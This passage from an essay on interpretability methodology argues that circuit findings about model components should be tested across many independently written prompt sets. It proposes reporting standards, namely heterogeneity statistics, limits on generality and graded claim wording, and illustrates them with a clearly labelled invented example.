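The replication would need little computing time. Five claims with 40 sets of 500 prompts each make 100,000 prompts. Each prompt needs one normal run and 63 ablated runs, because three types of ablation are applied to the component and to each of 20 control heads. On four models, that is 25.6 million runs. If a GPU processes 500 short prompts a second, which is realistic for models with a few billion parameters, the work takes one GPU about 14 hours.

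People's time would cost far more. If each set takes a day to write, the 200 sets would take 200 working days, or ten per team. Checking would add to this, as the experts in Bai and colleagues' study spent an average of 2.2 hours per project. A pilot with one claim would take each team only two days and provide a first estimate of tau for planning the rest.

### Who decides whether a stimulus set is valid?

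If a head's effect reverses on a team's dataset, defenders of the original claim may say that the dataset tests something else. Experts have no agreed standard for settling this. In the talk *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chenhao Tan notes that even human reviewers disagree about what it means for a study to generalise. In Bai and colleagues' study, the agent sometimes accepted that a finding generalised because early layers had a similar function in a new model, but the human experts considered that insufficient.

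The coordinators can reduce such disputes by agreeing with the original researchers on the range of prompts before anyone writes a set. Before anyone runs the ablations, independent judges rate whether each set falls within that range, and the original researchers record any objections. The group reports the results with and without the disputed sets. If the verdict depends on those sets, the original researchers can narrow their claim to exclude them, but they need to test the narrower claim on new prompts.

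Ratings of general quality should not decide which sets to keep, since they explained none of the variation between Huber and colleagues' designs.

### Does computational work need many labs?

One researcher with one GPU could run the whole experiment, so the reason to involve many teams is to get prompts that differ in ways one team would not think of. Suppose that half of the variance in true effects (0.045 of 0.09) comes from differences between teams, and the other half from differences between sets by the same team:

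| Who writes the 40 sets | Standard error of the mean |
|---|---|
| 20 teams, 2 sets each | 0.06 |
| 4 teams, 10 sets each | 0.11 |
| 1 team, 40 sets | 0.21 |

A single team would also not notice the problem, because its own sets would vary less than sets from different teams. It would calculate a standard error of about 0.03, roughly a sixth of the true figure.

Nobody knows how much circuit results depend on which team writes the prompts. Landy and colleagues found that knowing which team designed a study did not help predict its effect size. But each team wrote only one set of materials per hypothesis, so they couldn't test whether two sets by the same team give similar results. Having each team write two sets makes that test possible. If results from the same team's sets are no more alike than results from different teams' sets, a single lab could write all the prompts for later replications.

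## What should an interpretability paper report?

A single research group can't recruit 20 teams, but it can show readers how widely its evidence applies. If a paper on the six-set example gave only the common-effect average, readers wouldn't know that ablating the head lowers the logit difference on two of the sets.

The psychologists Simons, Shoda and Lindsay (2017) addressed part of this problem in *Constraints on Generality (COG)*, asking that every empirical paper state which people, materials and procedures its findings cover, and justify that range. Without such a statement, they argue, readers assume the broadest possible range. They also argue that leaving later studies to discover the limits has not worked, because strong claims tend to persist even after contrary evidence appears.

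A paper about a model component needs such a statement and numbers showing how the effect varies. The standard below has eight items. The label "Inference" marks claims based on the cases and statistics in earlier sections rather than on a published proposal for circuits.

| What to report | Failure it prevents | Source |
|---|---|---|
| The range of prompts the claim covers, and how the authors drew their stimulus sets from it | Readers assume the claim covers all text | Simons and colleagues |
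| The effect on each set with its interval, in a forest plot | Opposite effects cancel out in an average | Simonsohn and colleagues, for meta-analyses |
| Tau and a prediction interval beside the mean | Readers mistake a precise mean for a forecast about new prompts | Meta-analysis; inference for circuits |
| The share of prompts, and of sets, with the opposite sign | A minority of reversals stays invisible | Tan and colleagues for prompts, Mathur and VanderWeele for studies; inference to report both |
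| Results under other reasonable ablations and metrics | The sign depends on one analyst's choice | Mahale; Miller and colleagues |
| Moderators named in advance, apart from those found later | An explanation fitted to the data passes for a prediction | Inference from the hidden-moderator dispute |
| Sets on which the effect failed, and sets left out | Authors keep only the sets that fit | Inference from Mahale's count of discarded analyses |
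| A statement of limits on generality | Nobody can tell whether a new result contradicts the claim | Simons and colleagues |

The two shares in the fourth row need to be calculated differently. Zero or mean ablation on a single prompt gives the same number every time, so researchers can count the prompts with a negative effect. For sets, they need to calibrate the estimates before counting, as in the meta-analysis. Suppose each set in the example has 100 prompts, and effects within a set follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The effect would be negative on about 21% of the prompts in set A, which has the largest positive average, and on 66% of those in set F. Because a head that does almost nothing will have tiny effects of both signs, researchers should also count only effects beyond a minimum size.

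A weak intervention can look like an absent effect, so a paper should also report how much the ablation changed the activations on each set. In *What Would Falsify It?*, for example, Eftekharizadeh (2026) tested whether a language model, when it explains an answer, draws on the hint that caused the answer. One of four models passed the planned test on one measure. But an audit found that the test intervention and its control had changed the activations by different amounts, so Eftekharizadeh reports the pass with the caveat that this difference could explain it.

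Exclusions can also distort a result. Mahale's rule for accepting circuits discarded 0.3% of the analyses that used one metric and 78% of those that used another, so one of the four metrics supplied 52% of the accepted circuits instead of 25%. Readers know this only because Mahale published the discard rate for each metric.

### Writing a statement of limits

Simons and colleagues distinguish the group that researchers sampled, such as students at one university, from the wider group they want to describe. The methods section describes the sample. A statement of limits identifies the wider group, gives reasons to think that the sample represents it, and lists the features of the materials and procedure that a direct replication must keep. For a circuit, the statement would cover the model, the prompts, the ablation and the metric.

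Authors should list the limits they know of, along with factors that experts would consider important even if nobody has tested them, but they don't have to foresee every possible moderator. Simons and colleagues suggest ending with a standard sentence saying that the authors have "no reason to believe that the results depend on other characteristics". This commits the authors to the scope they state, so if a paper claims that a head copies names in English sentences about two people, any set of such sentences is a fair test.

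One of their sample statements of limits is for a finding whose sign differs between students. Students watched videos of people in mild distress and, on average, were more willing to help those who showed more of it. For a sizable minority, willingness reliably fell as the distress shown increased. The sample statement explains which videos and students the finding should cover, but doesn't mention this minority. A paper that states the limits of its finding therefore still needs to report the share of opposite effects.

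Research on language models has its own precedent, the "Bender Rule" that researchers should name the languages they studied. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) recall it in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, noting that many papers make claims about language in general after testing only English. They also point out that most circuit analyses study a single model, often at a single point in training.

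### What other proposals leave out

Several published proposals would make circuit research more reliable, but they mostly don't measure how findings vary between kinds of prompt. Bootstrapping only resamples existing prompts, so it can't reveal a reversal on prompts that nobody collected. A statement can meet Mahale's filability criterion and still be wrong about other prompts, unless researchers include different stimulus sets among the choices they vary.

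Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, focus on the step from a measurement to a causal conclusion. An identification assumption is a condition that must hold for that conclusion to follow. For the IOI circuit, they would list three: the circuit includes every pathway that contributes to the task, patching does not activate a parallel pathway, and the logit difference captures the behaviour of interest. They want each paper to:

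1. say in the abstract whether it makes a causal claim
2. name the strategy that supports the claim
3. list the assumptions in a numbered section
4. test each core assumption, or say what would count against it
5. explain how the conclusions would change if an assumption failed.

Lin and Liu's audit suggests that papers rarely do this. None of the ten papers had a section on identification assumptions, although six discussed such assumptions in part. Five treated a score such as faithfulness as support for a causal claim without separating the two, and another three partly did so. Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately and a single coder rated them, so the counts don't show how common the problem is.

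A second audit of 30 papers also found no such section, but its two coders saw only titles, abstracts and basic details, so they could hardly have found one in the main text. Lin and Liu also say that Wang and colleagues never engaged with the problem of parallel pathways in the IOI circuit. That seems too harsh, because Wang and colleagues reported the backup heads that take over after ablation.

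Lin and Liu list assumptions for activation patching, but none concerns the range of prompts. A team that tested only sets A, B and C could follow all five steps and still conclude that the head in the example always does harm.

Shared benchmarks compare methods, and a method can score well even if the sign of a particular head's effect depends on the type of prompt. *MIB* compares methods for finding circuits on four tasks: IOI, arithmetic and two kinds of multiple-choice question. It fixes the corrupted version of each prompt, since a different corruption can change the task. For example, replacing "Mary" with a random name tests whether the model prefers the right name to a random one, rather than to "John". *MIB* also scores each method at ten circuit sizes, so researchers can't pick a favourable one. Its hidden test set for IOI contains new names and objects, but the prompts are of the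 same kind.

Two other proposals do ask for evidence from new settings. Lan and colleagues suggest that future guidelines could require every confirmed claim to pass its tests on prompts outside the original distribution. Bai and colleagues include generalisation in their checklist for evaluating projects, but a project can pass with one successful example on a new model. One example is weak evidence when signs vary. A team that started with set A and picked one of the other five sets at random would have had a 40% chance of picking B or C and seeing a clear replication.

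### Matching the wording to the evidence

Joshi and colleagues grade claims by the kind of evidence they need. "Sentiment is decodable from layer 6" reports a correlation, "ablating these heads degrades performance" reports the result of an intervention, and "this head does X" asserts a mechanism. They used language models to rate 186 claims from papers on model internals and found that about half could suggest more than the evidence supports. The proportion is uncertain, since estimates from seven models given the same instructions ranged from 34% to 66%. The scheme is also inconsistent about "encodes", which asserts a mechanism in the instructions for raters but needs only a correlation in the checklist for authors.

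These grades don't reflect how many kinds of prompt a study covered. "Ablating the head lowers the logit difference" reports an intervention whether the evidence comes from one stimulus set or 50. Authors therefore need a second scale, which is again an inference:

| Wording | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| "On these prompts, ablating the head lowered the logit difference" | A correct ablation and the average over the prompts |
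| "On prompts of this kind, ablating the head lowers it" | Fresh prompts from the same source that played no part in choosing the head, and an interval beyond a minimum effect |
| "On average, across short English prompts about capitals, ablating the head lowers it" | Several sets that cover the named range, preferably by different writers, and a random-effects interval beyond the minimum |
| "In general, across short English prompts about capitals, ablating the head lowers it" | The same, plus evidence that few sets have the opposite effect and that other ablations and metrics agree |
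| "This head does X" | A description that correctly predicts the head's effect where rival descriptions predict something else, and a comparison with control heads |

The first wording needs no confidence interval because it covers only those prompts, and their average can be calculated exactly.

Few single papers can justify the claim that an effect holds "in general". Suppose a team tests six sets and the effect has the same sign on all of them. If the sets are independent draws from the range, the true share of sets with the opposite sign could still be as high as 39%, at 95% confidence. It would take 59 sets without a reversal to bring that limit below 5%. Assuming the effects are normally distributed can reduce the number, but six sets are too few to check the assumption.

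Of the heads discussed so far, head 10.7 in GPT-2 small comes closest to justifying the last wording. The description "suppresses the copying of earlier words" fits its behaviour on web text, on IOI prompts, and on both true and false statements. It doesn't account for all of the head's effect, though, so "mainly suppresses copying" would be safer. "Context head" is too strong a label for head 9.3 in Gemma-2b. The evidence supports only a claim such as "when the prompt stated a false capital in one sentence, ablating head 9.3 made that capital more likely".

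Naming the prompts in the same sentence as the finding is safer than making the claim vaguer or just putting it in the past tense. Even when Mahale described the IOI circuit so coarsely that only two descriptions were possible, 39.5% of pairs of analyses disagreed about which was right. *Generics in science communication* (2026) found that laypeople judged past-tense conclusions to be substantially more generalisable than psychologists and biomedical researchers did. Interpretability papers have a more expert audience, but their conclusions also reach policymakers and journalists.

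### A specimen results paragraph

Here is a full report of the six-set example. The effects are invented, and so are the details about the prompts, the seventh set and the other analyses.

> We studied how head H affects the choice between the right capital and a wrong one in English prompts of up to 50 words. Two of us each wrote three sets of 100 prompts before running any ablations. Mean-ablating H raised the logit difference on sets A, B and C (+0.80, +0.55 and +0.40) and lowered it on sets E and F (−0.25 and −0.40). The effect on set D was unclear (+0.10). The standard error was 0.10 on each set. The mean effect was 0.20 (95% interval −0.29 to 0.69) and tau was 0.46 (0.27 to 1.14), so we can't tell whether H helps or hurts on average. On a new set from this range, we would expect an effect between −1.07 and 1.47. The effect was negative on 43% of the 600 prompts, from 21% in set A to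 66% in set F. Zero ablation gave the same sign on every set except D. When we measured the log-probability of the right answer instead, we could no longer distinguish the effect on set E from zero. As planned, we excluded a seventh set, G (effect −0.70), because the model got more than 20% of its prompts wrong. We had predicted that longer prompts would reverse the effect, but they did not. We noticed afterwards that sets A, B and C contain questions and sets D, E and F contain statements. This might explain the difference in sign, but we have not tested it on new sets. We expect similar results with other countries. We tested one model and have no evidence about other models, other languages or longer prompts.

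A forest plot would accompany the text. In this one, each "o" marks an estimate and the dashes show its 95% interval. The last line shows the prediction interval for a new set:

```
           -1       -0.5        0        +0.5      +1       +1.5
Set A                           |           ----o----
Set B                           |      ----o----
Set C                           |   ----o----
Set D                         --|-o----
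Set E                  ----o----|
Set F               ----o----   |
Mean                      ------|---o----------
New set    ---------------------|---o-------------------------
```

Including set G would reduce the simple average from 0.20 to 0.07. Readers can calculate this only because the text gives the effect for set G. The abstract could be much shorter: "Ablating head H improves the model's choice of capital on some kinds of short English prompt and worsens it on others."

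### Ritual, exploration and narrow claims

Authors could complete a checklist like this without thinking. Lin and Liu accept that sections on assumptions could become boilerplate, and want reviewers to tell real assumptions from perfunctory ones. But they also supply templates for authors to copy, which makes boilerplate easier to write. Trott reprints the existing checklist from NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, whose guidelines say that claims should reflect how far the results can be expected to generalise. A stricter test is whether another team could use a paper's statement of limits to decide if a new stimulus set falls within the claimed range.

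Most of the eight items call for measurements, which are harder to fill in with empty statements, but fields can also settle on the wrong measurement. Wu, Duan and colleagues (2025) examined 100 meta-analyses from each discipline in *What can we learn from 1,000 meta-analyses across 10 different disciplines?*, most of them published around November 2021. Of the 1,000, 72% reported I², but only 26% reported tau or its square, which readers need to tell how large the variation between studies was in the units of the effect.

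Few of these meta-analyses looked closely for the causes of that variation. Heterogeneity was typically high in all ten disciplines, but more than half of the meta-analyses used meta-regression in only three. In medicine, 21 of the 100 meta-analyses used it, and about six of those included more than one explanatory variable. Some meta-analyses had too few studies for meta-regression, though Wu, Duan and colleagues found that it could be used more widely even in disciplines with small meta-analyses.

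These disciplines have had guidelines for years, so a recommendation alone is unlikely to change what interpretability papers contain. Conferences could instead require a data file with the effect on every prompt in every set. Readers could then calculate tau and the shares of opposite effects even if the paper doesn't report them.

Another objection is that early research needs freedom to try things. Joshi and colleagues say that their checklist should not discourage exploration, and that a paper with clear limits contributes more than one that overstates its evidence. Eftekharizadeh combined exploration with a strict test by dividing the study's questions into one part for developing methods, one for fixing the remaining choices and one for a single final test. Eftekharizadeh could change methods freely in the first part, and reports the two abandoned there. A failure in the final test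 counts only as "not established", since the effect might still exist by a route the study did not examine.

Strict tests can also lead to discoveries. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026), a study of small transformers, set numerical pass marks before the analysis and attributes three of the project's most useful results to clear failures to meet them. One was that, late in training, attribution scores can be negatively correlated with the patching effects they estimate. A purely exploratory paper could skip the prediction interval and use the first wording in the table, "on these prompts". It should still report how many components and sets the researchers searched, because readers need those numbers to judge how surprising the result is.

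Narrow claims can also be correct and useful. Trott distinguishes research that describes one case from research that seeks general laws. Someone who wants to repair a fault in one model on one type of input needs only the first kind, and a circuit for 15 sentence templates may be enough. Simons and colleagues concede that reviewers may find a paper less exciting if it tightly limits its claims, but argue that such a paper probably makes a more accurate contribution. They also argue that clear limits make later replications more likely to succeed.

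Narrowing a claim after it fails is a problem when authors don't disclose the change. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* presents setting pass marks in advance as a safeguard against this. The Mamba-2 study mentioned earlier did disclose that it had narrowed its claim about line breaks.
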